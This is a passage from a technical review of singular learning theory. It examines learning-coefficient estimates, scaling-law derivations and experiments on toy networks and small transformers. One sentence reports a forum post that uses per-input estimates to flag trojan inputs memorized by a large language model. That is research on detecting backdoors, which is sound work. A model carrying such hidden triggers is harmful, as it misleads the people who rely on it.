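Li and Maddison provide better evidence that optimization matters. They fitted a seven-parameter version of this quadratic model, including mini-batch noise, to Pythia-like language models with up to 2 billion parameters. It predicted the loss of runs with up to 1,000 times the compute of those in the fit better than the Hoffmann formula did. It also predicted how the loss changed with batch size when the model size and number of tokens were fixed. The loss therefore depends on batch size as well as d and n, which it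 would not if the data term reflected only sample size. The quadratic model needed a further correction for normalization layers when batches were small.

Tuning can also distort comparisons between scaling studies. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms Hoffmann's advice on dividing compute between parameters and data. It also cites Porian and colleagues (2024), who traced the disagreement between Hoffmann and Kaplan to the last layer's compute, warm-up length and optimizer tuning at each scale.

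Other theories derive the exponent from the data alone. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), the limit is how far back in the text a model can detect correlations. Suppose that correlations between tokens at distance ℓ fall as ℓ^(−v). Sampling noise in a correlation is about 1/√n, so a learner needs about ℓ^(2v) tokens to see it. With n tokens, the useful context is then about n^(1/(2v)) tokens long. If the loss still to be gained from a longer context falls as ℓ^(−u), the data exponent is

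u/(2v)

Both quantities can be measured without training a large model. For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, u = 0.325 and v = 0.88, which gives a predicted value of about 0.18. The loss curves of trained networks were consistent with this value, with no constant adjusted to fit. The prediction assumes that a network quickly learns whatever it can detect within the useful context, so it would fail for a slow enough optimizer.

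*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly derives the Hoffmann formula from the spectrum of a kernel that describes dependencies in the data, averaged over the tasks in the training mix. By contrast, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that in two-layer transformers the data exponent stayed near 0.5 while the parameter exponent changed steadily with the entropy of the dataset. In those small models, at least, the data exponent looks less sensitive to the data than purely statistical theories suggest. Repeating one set of scaling runs on the same text with several well-tuned optimizers would be a direct way to separate the influence of the data from that of the optimizer.

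### Vaintrob's finite-size objection

A finite model must eventually run out of directions to learn, and the 1/n law then returns. For a Bayesian learner in the regression model, this happens at n of about d^p, when even the last direction can be distinguished from the noise. If all constant factors are 1, a model with 70 billion parameters and p = 1.35 reaches this point at about 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens, or 300 times Chinchilla's training data (own calculation).

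Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, makes a more general objection of this kind. He accepts Watanabe's theorems and is willing to treat training as approximately Bayesian, but he calls the argument that the theory is mathematically correct "for realistic models, true but boring". He doubts that the limit of infinite n is informative about networks with very many parameters, since in the worst case the n needed to approach that limit grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

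The second part of the objection is that singularities are fragile. A minimum is singular in an interesting way only if certain quantities are exactly zero. A small mismatch between the architecture and the data usually makes them slightly nonzero, and the minimum then behaves like an ordinary one in the large-n limit, apart from the effects of exact symmetries of the network. A nearly singular loss can still behave like a singular one over some range of n, but one has to show that this range exists.

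Vaintrob's main example is a network that learns a fixed matrix M as the product of two thinner matrices. He leaves out the mathematics, but a specific case, calculated for this report, shows the difficulty. Let M be a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, let the inner width of the product be 100, and let the loss be half the squared difference between the product and M. By symmetry, only the singular values of M matter. Vaintrob notes that in real weight matrices, most singular values fall with their index i roughly as i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. The calculation below uses α = 0.4.

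Getting a strongly singular problem requires replacing M with a simpler matrix, such as one that keeps M's ten largest singular values and sets the rest to zero.

| Target matrix | λ |
|---|---|
| Only the ten largest singular values kept | about 53,500 |
| All singular values kept | 95,000 |
| Upper limit, d/2 | 100,000 |

For the full matrix, λ is only 5% below the limit. That reduction comes from an exact symmetry, because multiplying one factor by any invertible 100 × 100 matrix and the other by its inverse leaves their product unchanged. The much larger reduction in the first row exists only for the simplified matrix.

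No sample size makes the simplified matrix a good approximation (own calculation). It would be a good guide if, for some n, the first ten singular values were visible in the data and the others were hidden. A singular value s is clearly visible when ns² is well above 1 and clearly hidden when ns² is well below 1. If the boundaries are set at 10 and 0.1, s² must fall by a factor of 100 between the last visible value and the first hidden one. With α = 0.4, i must increase 316-fold for that to happen. If the tenth value is visible, the first hidden one would be number 3,162, but the matrix has only 1,000. The simplified matrix also lacks 77% of the squared size of M.

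This supports Vaintrob's claim that a power-law spectrum leaves no gap for a singular approximation to use, but it does not show that the true limit is unreachable. In the same example, the flattest direction that distinguishes the best product from its neighbours has a curvature of about 0.0002, so n must be well above 5,000 if each observation shows the whole matrix with unit noise in every entry (own calculation). Many directions fluctuating together could raise that number considerably, but the example does not establish the exponential requirement, which is a worst case.

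His other example is a network that learns addition modulo a prime. A mean-field theory, which treats each hidden unit as an independent draw from a common distribution, predicts the network's free energy, and Vaintrob reports that experiments confirm the prediction. The leading term of the free energy is the number of units multiplied by an integral over the distribution. This term does not come from the neighbourhood of any one singular point, and it need not be rational, although a learning coefficient must be.

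The objection also affects results that seemed to favour the singular theory. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on linear networks in which some matrices had exactly reduced rank, so the gap was built in. Chen and Murfet simplify the distribution of text by dropping modes with small singular values. Their approach perhaps comes closest to answering Vaintrob, because the temperature determines which modes count. But if the singular values of text also follow a power law, many modes will lie close to any cutoff, and the simplified and true distributions will be hard to distinguish.

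Vaintrob thinks the measurements are valuable and does not want researchers to abandon them. He thinks most of them are thermodynamic, meaning they describe how a distribution over parameters responds to temperature or to a change in the data. The variance-based estimator (nβ)² Var[L_n(w)] is the heat capacity used in physics, with 1/(nβ) as the temperature (own calculation). It is meaningful at every temperature, even if it has not levelled off at a learning coefficient.

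He believes that in practice λ̂ does not level off as the theory requires, though he says he would be happy to be wrong. Cai's estimates for digit classifiers support this view because they kept rising as the penalty weakened, although the sampler may have caused part of that rise. On the thermodynamic reading, two networks can still be compared at the same nβ and γ, but one cannot expect to get the free energy by multiplying the value measured at nβ = 10 by log n for a trillion tokens.

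## Experiments on small networks

Much of the case for applying Watanabe's theory to trained networks comes from experiments on small networks, where researchers can sometimes derive the critical points, sample the posterior or generate unlimited data. Chen and colleagues studied the toy model of superposition, and Hoogland and colleagues studied a transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its input. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks that learn modular addition. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent trained to find a goal on a grid.

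| Study | Use of data | State at the end of training | Optimizer | Posterior sampled for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, superposition | 1,000 examples, reused for 4,500 or 5,000 epochs | On a plateau of the loss | Mini-batch SGD | Yes, over all parameters and for many values of n |
| Cullen and colleagues, modular addition | A fixed set, reused many times | Training loss near zero | Described as SGD | Near checkpoints, to estimate λ |
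| Hoogland and colleagues, linear regression | One pass over 128 million sequences | Loss still falling | Adam | Near checkpoints, to estimate λ |
| Elliott and colleagues, grid | New episodes at every step, generated by the current policy | Policy close to optimal, λ̂ still falling | Adam | Near checkpoints, to estimate λ |

### The toy model of superposition

A network is in superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions. Chen and colleagues used a toy network that compresses six inputs into two numbers. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the six vectors in the plane that form the polygons and b contains six biases. Only one input is non-zero at a time, and its value is a random number between 0 and 1.

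Three numbers classify the known critical points: how many corners the polygon of vectors has, how many unused inputs have a positive bias, and how many corners have a bias so negative that their output is always zero. This gives 18 families, of which 15 are squares, two are pentagons and one is the hexagon. The hexagon has the lowest loss and the squares have the highest. Going from a pentagon to a hexagon fixes one more vector and its bias, three numbers in all, so λ rises by 3/2.

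To see which polygon the posterior favours, Chen and colleagues drew ten datasets for each n. For each dataset they ran six chains of the No-U-Turn Sampler with a standard normal prior and kept 3,000 samples. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. The free energy formula predicts the switch where

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

which gives n ≈ 601. The left side is the hexagon's advantage in total loss. On the right are its higher λ and a penalty from the prior, which disfavours the hexagon's longer vectors. Without the prior term, the prediction would be 445 (own calculation). A bounded term can therefore shift the critical n by a third even in a network with 18 parameters.

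The match is less exact than it looks, because the paper defines the likelihood with half the squared error but the loss with the full squared error. Using half the squared error throughout would move the predicted switch to about n = 1,320 (own calculation). Either the sampler used the full squared error, or terms missing from the formula offset the difference. Chen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison below n = 400, where their classification of the samples becomes uncertain.

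The training experiments used a fixed dataset of 1,000 examples and ran SGD with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. The first set of runs started close to a high-loss square to make transitions easier to observe. The paper's appendix shows seven runs with a transition out of 30 random seeds. The second set had 400 runs, which started from posterior samples at n = 100.

Training moved between the same kinds of critical point that dominate the posterior. Some runs went from one square to another with lower loss. Others went from a square to the pentagon, then to the pentagon with one positive bias. At each jump, the loss fell and λ̂ rose. Chen and colleagues propose that such jumps have a "Bayesian antecedent", meaning that the posterior makes the same transition at some sample size. Their free energy curves suggest an antecedent for every observed transition except two, for which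 the analysis is inconclusive. Many of the curves use estimated coefficients, which are unreliable at high-loss critical points.

This supports the theory less than it may seem to. If one ignores the bounded terms, a move to lower loss has an antecedent exactly when λ rises. Gradient descent lowers the loss anyway, and in this model the critical points with lower loss generally have higher λ. Any method that descends from one critical point to the next would therefore produce the same pattern. Deep linear networks also pass near saddles of successively lower loss during training.

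The two sequences differ most clearly at the end. At n = 1,000, the size of the training set, the formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon over the pentagon, and about 31 to 1 for the pentagon over its variant with a positive bias (own calculation). But SGD went from the pentagon to the variant, and Chen and colleagues never observed it going from the pentagon to the hexagon. The variant should not dominate the posterior at any n, because the pentagon has a lower free energy than the variant until n is about 1,600, and the hexagon does from about 200 onwards (own calculation). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a posterior transition need not have a counterpart in training, for example when a high barrier separates the two regions.

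### Why training time is not sample size

In the posterior, n determines how much a difference in loss matters relative to a difference in λ. Increasing n can shift probability between distant regions without following a path between them, but training has to follow a path. In the superposition experiments, the network moved through several critical points during training while n stayed at 1,000.

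The time spent on a plateau depends on quantities that don't appear in the free energy formula. Near a saddle with downward curvature h, a small displacement δ grows as δ exp(ht), so leaving the saddle takes about (1/h) log(1/δ). Starting 0.0001 from the saddle instead of 0.01 doubles this time but doesn't change the posterior's critical n (own calculation).

In one-pass training, the number of examples used grows with time at a rate set by the batch size. If two runs follow nearly the same path step for step and one uses batches four times as large, the larger-batch run will have used four times as many examples by each transition. The posterior's critical n is the same for both. Comparing runs with different batch sizes can therefore show whether the number of examples or the number of steps controls a transition.

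### Modular addition and grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. Researchers often study grokking in networks that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p. There are only p² possible pairs, and the network trains repeatedly on a random subset of them.

Cullen and colleagues derive learning coefficients (λ) for a network with one hidden layer whose units square their input. Each unit has 2p input weights and p output weights. Multiplying a unit's input weights by a constant and dividing its output weights by the constant's square doesn't change the network's output, so a unit generically contributes (3p − 1)/2 to λ, which is ½ less than the regular value. A solution has a much lower λ only if it is special in some way, such as using fewer distinct units. By their count, using one unit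 fewer lowers λ by 145 at p = 97. However, an unused unit still contributes about p/2, because its output weights must stay at zero if its input weights are non-zero, so the reduction is closer to 97 (own calculation).

In their account, grokking is a move from a memorizing basin with a higher learning coefficient (λ) to a generalizing basin with a lower one. They report that estimates of λ during training track the onset of generalization. The theory explains why the generalizing basin is preferable, but not why the network takes so long to reach it. When two solutions fit the training data equally well and n is large, the posterior favours the one with the lower λ from the start. With a difference in λ of 97 and 5,000 training pairs, the advantage would be about 826 nats (own calculation). Cullen and colleagues make the same distinction and attribute the timing to the optimizer.

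The memorizing solution also has no learning coefficient in Watanabe's original sense, because it minimizes the empirical loss L_n but generally not the population loss L. One can still define a coefficient from the volume around a minimum of L_n, but it describes how the Gibbs posterior narrows as β increases on a fixed dataset, rather than as more data arrive (own calculation).

Grokking in this form can't happen when every training example is new, because memorizing old answers doesn't lower the loss and performance is the same on training and test examples. Modular addition soon runs out of new examples. With p = 97 there are 9,409 pairs, and batches of 512 would draw that many in 19 steps (own calculation).

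A related transition could still occur in a single pass if the same facts keep recurring, as common sums do across many documents. Suppose, for illustration, that memorizing one sum adds 1 to λ and learning the general rule adds 200. Memorizing has the lower coefficient while fewer than 200 sums are common enough to be worth storing. With more data, rarer sums become worth storing, and once there are more than 200, the rule has the lower coefficient (own calculation). An experiment could test this by varying how often individual sums occur in a stream of otherwise new text.

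### In-context linear regression

Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with 51,717 parameters on sequences of eight pairs (x, y). Each sequence has its own hidden vector t with four components, and y equals t·x plus noise of variance 0.125. To predict y well, the network must infer t from the earlier pairs in the sequence, which is called in-context learning. Each of the 500,000 training steps used 256 new sequences.

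They divided training into five stages at the points where λ̂ levelled off.

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ | What the network learned or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts values near zero, the best guess without context |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the earlier pairs |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Becomes worse on unusually large inputs |
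| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Becomes worse still on large inputs |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

In the first two stages, loss falls and λ̂ rises, as expected, but the timing doesn't fit a posterior conditioned on all the data seen so far. If the rise of 149 in λ̂ is accurate, the formula would favour the in-context solution after about 400 sequences, less than two training steps. Even if λ rose by d/2, the largest possible amount, the switch would come after about 138,000 sequences, or 541 steps, and the network had not started the second stage by then. Both estimates are this report's own calculations and ignore the bounded terms. The transition was therefore probably delayed by the optimizer rather than by a lack of data.

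The two stretches of falling λ̂ are harder to reconcile with the theory. Because the loss and λ̂ both fell, the formula ranks the later solution above the earlier one at every n, if the bounded terms are ignored. Hoogland and colleagues note that one would not expect an ideal Bayesian learner to concentrate on the more complex solution first, and they call a full explanation an open problem.

They partly attribute the fall in λ̂ to the network's normalization layers. Even without weight decay, many weights in the last of these layers shrank to zero during the third and fourth stages, which made some of the weights that follow irrelevant to the output. Gradient noise may have contributed, since the learning rate peaked at step 250,000, during the fourth stage. Larsson's analysis describes a similar drift towards more degenerate regions, but only when the noise is equally strong in all directions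 and the network starts at zero loss. The fall in λ̂ might also reflect smaller curvatures rather than more free directions, because a strong localization penalty makes the estimate sensitive to both.

Training runs with four other random seeds went through similar stages. Elliott and colleagues also cite *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll and colleagues, 2025), which studies the same kind of task, as evidence that the estimate rises in some transitions.

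### An agent that generates its own data

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions, so its current policy determines what data it sees next. Elliott and colleagues trained an agent to move a mouse around an 11 × 11 grid containing a piece of cheese. The reward for reaching the cheese shrinks with every step. In their main setting, each further step multiplies the reward by 0.98. The cheese is placed in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest.

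They replace the loss with the regret, which is the best possible expected reward minus the agent's expected reward. They build a posterior from episodes that earlier policies produced, weighting each episode by how much more or less likely it is under the policy being evaluated than under the policy that produced it. They prove a free energy formula for this posterior, with λ defined by the regret. Their main assumption is that no possible episode earns more than the best expected reward from its starting position, which holds when actions have predictable results. The formula needs a further condition at a local minimum that is not global, and one would have to check this condition for the intermediate policies in their experiment.

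Each of the 8,138 training steps used 9,600 new episodes. The distribution of episodes changed with the policy, but the regret is a fixed function of w, and each batch gave an unbiased estimate of the regret's gradient. In this respect, the training resembles one-pass training on a fixed distribution.

The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability. It then learned to take a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. Across 25 runs, λ̂ averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three phases, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. In some other settings, the agent skipped the second phase. In every run, λ̂ fell gradually during the last phase, although the policy barely changed.

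Elliott and colleagues suggest matching n to the total number of episodes used so far. This correctly predicts the order of the phases but not their timing. The first policy wastes half its moves along the top and left walls. When the cheese is in the corner, its return is about 0.066 lower per episode than the second policy's, and this adds about 0.026 to its average regret. Given the measured rise in λ̂, the posterior should switch within about 40,000 episodes, or roughly four training steps. Elliott and colleagues' fitted formula for the actual transition gives about 990 steps, more than 200 times as many (own calculation). The true λ could rise by more than λ̂ does, which would narrow the gap between the two estimates.

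The effect of the cheese's location doesn't fit the theory well either. Elliott and colleagues say that placing the cheese at random more often strengthens the incentive to leave the first phase. If λ stays the same, a larger gain in regret should make the posterior's transition happen earlier. Yet raising the share of random placements from 40% to 70% delays the transition by about 206 steps (own calculation from their fit).

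### Which findings depend on convergence or reuse

A network can go through stages in which the loss falls and λ̂ rises without reusing data or converging. The regression transformer and the grid agent both did so on fresh data. Both also had long periods in which λ̂ fell, so a falling λ̂ doesn't require a fixed dataset either. These results describe the estimate λ̂ rather than λ itself, however, and none of the intermediate checkpoints in the regression run is known to be a minimum.

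The delayed jump in test performance that defines grokking requires reusing training data. The posterior transition from pentagon to hexagon depends on the sampler reaching equilibrium at each sample size n and does not depend on how SGD behaves.

Every SGD run in the superposition experiments reused 1,000 examples, so the experiments did not test whether one-pass training goes through the posterior's transitions in the same order or at related sample sizes. The model suits this test because its critical points are known and unlimited inputs can be generated. One could train it on new examples with several batch sizes and learning rates, record how many examples it had seen at each transition, and compare those numbers with the posterior's critical sample sizes. A second set of runs on a fixed dataset, with the same number of steps, would show which transitions depend on reusing examples.

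## Language models: what learning-coefficient studies have found

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked λ̂ in a small language model. Several later studies use a model of the same design, so much of the evidence about language models comes from one architecture and one training method.

### Five stages in a model with 3 million parameters

The model is a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer, 3,355,016 parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. An attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens in a sequence and passes on information mainly from those with the highest weights. Hoogland and colleagues trained the model on text from the Pile for 50,000 steps, with 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step. They used AdamW with a constant learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.05.

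Training lasted a single epoch and used 5 million sequences, or about 5.1 billion tokens. It ended before exhausting the available text, so no sequence was repeated unless the Pile itself contained a duplicate. The model was trained on about 1,500 tokens per parameter, more than Olmo 3 7B (own calculation).

At each checkpoint, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 SGLD chains of 200 steps on separate text, with nβ = 21.7, γ = 100 and a step size of 0.001. They set nβ to m/log m, where m = 100 is the sampler's batch size. The usual rule, n/log n, would have given about 324,000 for the 5 million training sequences (own calculation). They avoided it because a larger nβ requires smaller steps, larger batches and longer chains. At these settings, a direction with curvature 4.6 makes half its full contribution to λ̂ (own calculation).

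| Steps | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses token positions and predicts common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Forms induction heads |
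| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

Measures unrelated to λ̂ showed what the model had learned. Around step 900, its predictions came within 0.3 nats of the best possible match to token-pair frequencies. Removing the information about token positions barely affected the loss before then, but raised it afterwards. An induction head completes repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely after the next A. It relies on previous-token heads in the first layer, which began to form one stage earlier.

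Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries between stages by fitting a smooth curve to the estimates and computing its slope with respect to the logarithm of training time. They placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. The result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, how flat the curve must be, and the use of a logarithmic time scale.

The last stage takes up two thirds of the run. The loss falls almost as much as in the induction stage, but λ̂ rises only a fifth as much. At this resolution, the estimate therefore barely reflects whatever the model learned in its last 33,000 steps.

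Five runs with different starting weights and batch orders all went through the first four stages. In three of them, the fifth stage split further. This agreement shows that the set-up produces the λ̂ curve reliably, but not that training reaches equilibrium. Runs that start from statistically similar weights and follow similar paths would also produce similar curves, even if they still depended on their starting weights.

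The free energy formula does not explain when the stages occur. For the induction stage, this report calculates from the measured changes in loss and λ̂, ignoring the bounded terms, that the posterior's transition would come at about 100 tokens, while a single training step uses 102,400. Even if λ rose by d/2, the largest possible amount, the same calculation would put the transition at about 76 million tokens, or step 740, but the stage began at step 8,500. The formula also does not explain the timing of the third stage, in which the loss and λ̂ both fall, as they did in two stages of the regression transformer.

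### Estimates for single attention heads

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, George Wang and colleagues examined the same training run one attention head at a time. Their sampler changes only the weights of one head and can use text from a different source than the training data. They used nβ = 30, γ = 200, a step size of 0.001 and four chains of 200 steps.

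The heads' estimates were similar early in training and then diverged. Wang and colleagues classified the heads by function. Besides the induction and previous-token heads, they found one head that attends to the current token. They called the rest multigram heads because these mainly help predict common token sequences, with or without gaps. Heads of the same type had λ̂ curves of similar shape. Four clustering algorithms gave largely the same groups, although each layer has only eight curves and Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more token sequences had higher final estimates, while induction heads and heads that match brackets had lower ones.

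On ordinary text, the two induction heads ended with nearly equal learning-coefficient estimates, but on computer code one had a clearly higher estimate. This suggested that it had specialized in patterns common in code. When Wang and colleagues disabled each head in turn, the head with the higher estimate mattered more for repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters.

They also used λ̂ to find a circuit, a group of components that work together. They sampled with a one-layer model's predictions as the target, so that the estimate reflected only simple token sequences. From the third stage on, this estimate fell in the first-layer multigram heads, which suggested that these heads were shifting from simple sequences to contributing to heads in the second layer. Interventions on the heads' outputs supported this for nested brackets. Using λ̂ to form hypotheses that other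 methods can test doesn't require it to equal a learning coefficient.

Three additional runs gave similar curves, but some runs had only one induction head, and some lacked the third stage, in which the estimate for the whole model falls. The original run's grouping of heads mostly held in the new runs, but it misclassified one previous-token head and failed to separate one current-token head.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the checkpoints are unlikely to be minima and that they cannot guarantee the values are accurate, but they expect the estimates to rank heads correctly. However, the penalty could reverse a ranking. Suppose one head has 1,000 directions with curvature 0.1 and another has 100 directions with curvature 100. Their true coefficients at a minimum are 500 and 50, but at these settings the estimates would be about 7 and 47 (own calculation). Estimates on code have a further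 problem, because the coefficient's definition requires the head's weights to be at a minimum of the loss on code, and a model trained on mixed text would generally not be at one even after converging.

Simpler measures showed much of the same development. Wang and colleagues report that the trace of the Hessian also shows the stage boundaries in this model. At the end of training, the trace ranked the heads in a similar order to λ̂, as did the rise in loss when a head's output was replaced with its output on another text. But in the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues, curvature statistics missed three of the four boundaries found with λ̂.

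Wang and colleagues report that the language model's largest Hessian eigenvalue reached about 5,000 during training, although the eigenvalues were usually much smaller. At nβ = 30 and γ = 200, Chen and Murfet's theorem about simplified data requires all curvatures to stay below 6.7, so it could not apply at a checkpoint with an eigenvalue that large. The step size is also too large there, because on a quadratic loss the walk would diverge in any direction with a curvature above about 130 (own calculation). The walk evidently did not diverge, so either such curvatures were rare or the loss grew more slowly than a quadratic away from the checkpoint.

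### Larger models and compressibility

Wang and colleagues repeated one comparison on Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. Again, the difference between learning-coefficient estimates on code and on ordinary text distinguished the previous-token head and most of the induction heads from the other heads.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compares λ̂ with how well the Pythia models withstand compression. One method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. Another, factorization, replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. The study found that λ̂ correlated closely with compressibility, in some cases linearly.

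It also proves that, for some two-part code, the excess description length depends on λ as n grows. A two-part code first transmits the model's parameters to some precision, then uses the model's predictions to encode the data more briefly. The result fits Lau and colleagues' interpretation of λ in terms of bits.

The theorem applies in a limit and at a minimum, but the correlation can arise without either. Rounding weights to a grid with spacing Δ raises a quadratic loss by an average of Δ²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. When the penalty is strong and the slope is small, λ̂ is also proportional to that trace. At the settings Chen and Murfet used for Pythia-6.9B, the rise in loss would be about 2.5Δ²λ̂ (own calculation). Ordinary curvature would therefore produce a linear relation between λ̂ and the damage from rounding. The correlation would support the singular theory specifically only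 if λ̂ predicted compressibility better than the trace does.

Sampling becomes harder to interpret at larger scale. One experiment in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses artificial strings and measures the loss only where a closing bracket comes next. It produced 49,588 estimates across checkpoints, using two chains for each. The table compares some of its settings with those for the small model.

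| Study and weights sampled | nβ | γ | Step size | Steps per chain | Curvature that counts for half (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, whole model | 21.7 | 100 | 0.001 | 200 | 4.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, one head | 30 | 200 | 0.001 | 200 | 6.7 |
| *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, one head | 1.77 | 0.012 | 0.000025 | 160 | about 225 |
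| The same study, whole model | 1.77 | 0.1 | 0.000005 | 210 | about 860 |

In the last two rows, the penalty is weak and the chains are so short that it has almost no effect. Only very sharply curved directions can contribute fully to the estimates. The step size also shrinks as the number of sampled weights grows, so a mildly curved direction contributes almost four times as much to the estimate for a head as to that for the whole model (own calculation). The estimates may still be useful for comparing the same component at different checkpoints, but comparing a head with a whole model would be misleading.

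### Responses to changes in the data

Since 2025, several studies have used the localized posterior to measure a different quantity, the susceptibility. It describes how some property φ of the model would respond if the training data changed slightly. Suppose that a fraction κ of the data came from a different source, on which the loss is L′. The susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) dE[φ]/dκ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

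with the derivative taken at κ = 0. The covariance is over samples from the localized posterior, here defined with the population loss. The second equality follows from differentiating the posterior's density. It allows researchers to estimate the response without changing the data, by recording φ and the two losses as the sampler moves.

This identity holds for the localized posterior around any w*, whether or not w* is a minimum. It applies to models whose training has not reached equilibrium, provided the sampler has. In this respect, susceptibilities suit such models better than λ does.

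Predicting what a network would do after real training on different data requires a further assumption. If the change in data adds a slope a in a direction with curvature h, the centre of the localized posterior moves by −nβa/(nβh + γ), while a fully converged network would move by −a/h. In flat directions, the posterior's response equals that of gradient flow continued from w* for a time nβ/γ. This time corresponds to about 217 steps of plain gradient descent at the model's learning rate, with the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model (own calculation). Susceptibilities therefore predict the effect of a little more training on new data, rather than of retraining from the start.

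*Structural Inference* (2025) introduced the method for small language models and measured how individual attention heads respond to different kinds of text, including token by token. Some heads' responses depended strongly on how much text came before the token, so a head can respond differently to two datasets partly because their contexts differ in length.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applied the method to a 3-million-parameter model with 16 heads. It describes each token in its context at step 49,900 by 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and maps the tokens so that those with similar values lie close together. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) looks for clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities. It reports that earlier studies of this kind recovered a link between repeated patterns in text and the heads that handle them in a 3-million-parameter transformer, but had established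 the method only for very small language models.

These studies use responses to describe a model's structure. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to connect changes in the data with changes in that structure. This connection would be useful in practice only if real training at least approximately followed the predicted response.

The most direct test of this comes from data other than text. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a 15-million-parameter transformer on 16 × 16 grids of occupied and empty sites. Every grid contained a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top. They used the susceptibilities at checkpoints to predict that this rule would be easier to learn from grids with fewer occupied sites. They then retrained the model on reweighted data, and it learned the rule faster from the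 sparser grids. The test confirms the direction of the effect but not its size.

*Interpreting Complexity*, a forum post, applies λ̂ to single inputs instead of whole datasets and reports that the resulting values can flag trojan inputs that a large language model has memorized. These values are not learning coefficients, because the gradient of the loss on one input is generally nonzero even at a minimum of the average loss (own inference).

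### Where λ̂ and circuits come apart

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model, which learned token pairs, began using positions and improved on common sequences at the same checkpoint as the two-layer model, step 900. However, λ̂ fell between steps 400 and 900 in the one-layer model, whereas it rose by 26.4 over the first 900 steps in the two-layer model. They did not investigate the cause. The sampler's penalty and step size also differed between the models, but the result shows that one cannot infer a particular change in behaviour from whether λ̂ rises or falls.

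An informal online report from 2026 tested the link between the learning coefficient and circuits in a toy model of superposition, where a sudden transition is easier to identify than in a model trained on text. The effective rank of the toy model's weight matrix can jump from about 1.81 to 2.00 during training. Of 20 runs that differed only in their random seed, about a quarter showed a clear plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the estimated learning coefficient, λ̂, was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen moments.

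In the test's control, run at a sparsity of 0.3, the network represented only two features and went through no such transition. Yet λ̂ drifted about three times as much as at a sparsity of 0.7, where the transition can occur. Individual features also emerged around step 700, before the jump in rank, but λ̂ changed with the jump. A drift in λ̂ is therefore not enough to show that a circuit is forming.

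One possible explanation for the threefold difference is how often inputs are active. If sparsity is the probability that an input is zero, inputs are active 70% of the time in the control and 30% in the other case. This could make the relevant curvatures about 2.3 times larger in the control, and under a strong penalty λ̂ would rise by the same factor (own calculation). λ̂ would still be unreliable as a detector of circuits, because a change in the scale of the loss could look like a change in structure. The report is not peer reviewed and concerns a toy network, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

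A language model's behaviour alone also shows a sequence of stages. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used regression to predict a model's token probabilities from simple statistics. The influence of single-token frequencies rose first and then declined as the influence of five-token sequences grew. The order was the same across architectures, datasets and model sizes. This shift from shorter to longer patterns resembles the first two stages of the small language model, so any measure that changes as a network learns longer patterns might show similar boundaries.

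### Which claims need equilibrium

λ̂ is a useful measurement if it changes whenever a model's structure changes, whatever the cause. But the claim that the structure changed because a new region of parameter space had lower free energy requires evidence that training selects regions the way the posterior does.

| Work | Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues | Stages in λ̂ coincide with changes in structure and behaviour | Estimates that are comparable across checkpoints |
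| Wang and colleagues | Heads with different functions have different λ̂ curves | Estimates that are comparable across heads |
| *Compressibility Measures Complexity* | λ̂ correlates with compressibility | Estimates that are comparable across models |
| The same study | The length of a code depends on λ | A minimum and the limit of large n |
| *Structural Inference*, *Embryology of a Language Model*, *Towards Spectroscopy* | Responses of the localized posterior reveal structure | A sampler that has reached equilibrium |
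| Hitchcock and colleagues | Responses can guide the choice of training data | Training that responds roughly as the localized posterior does |

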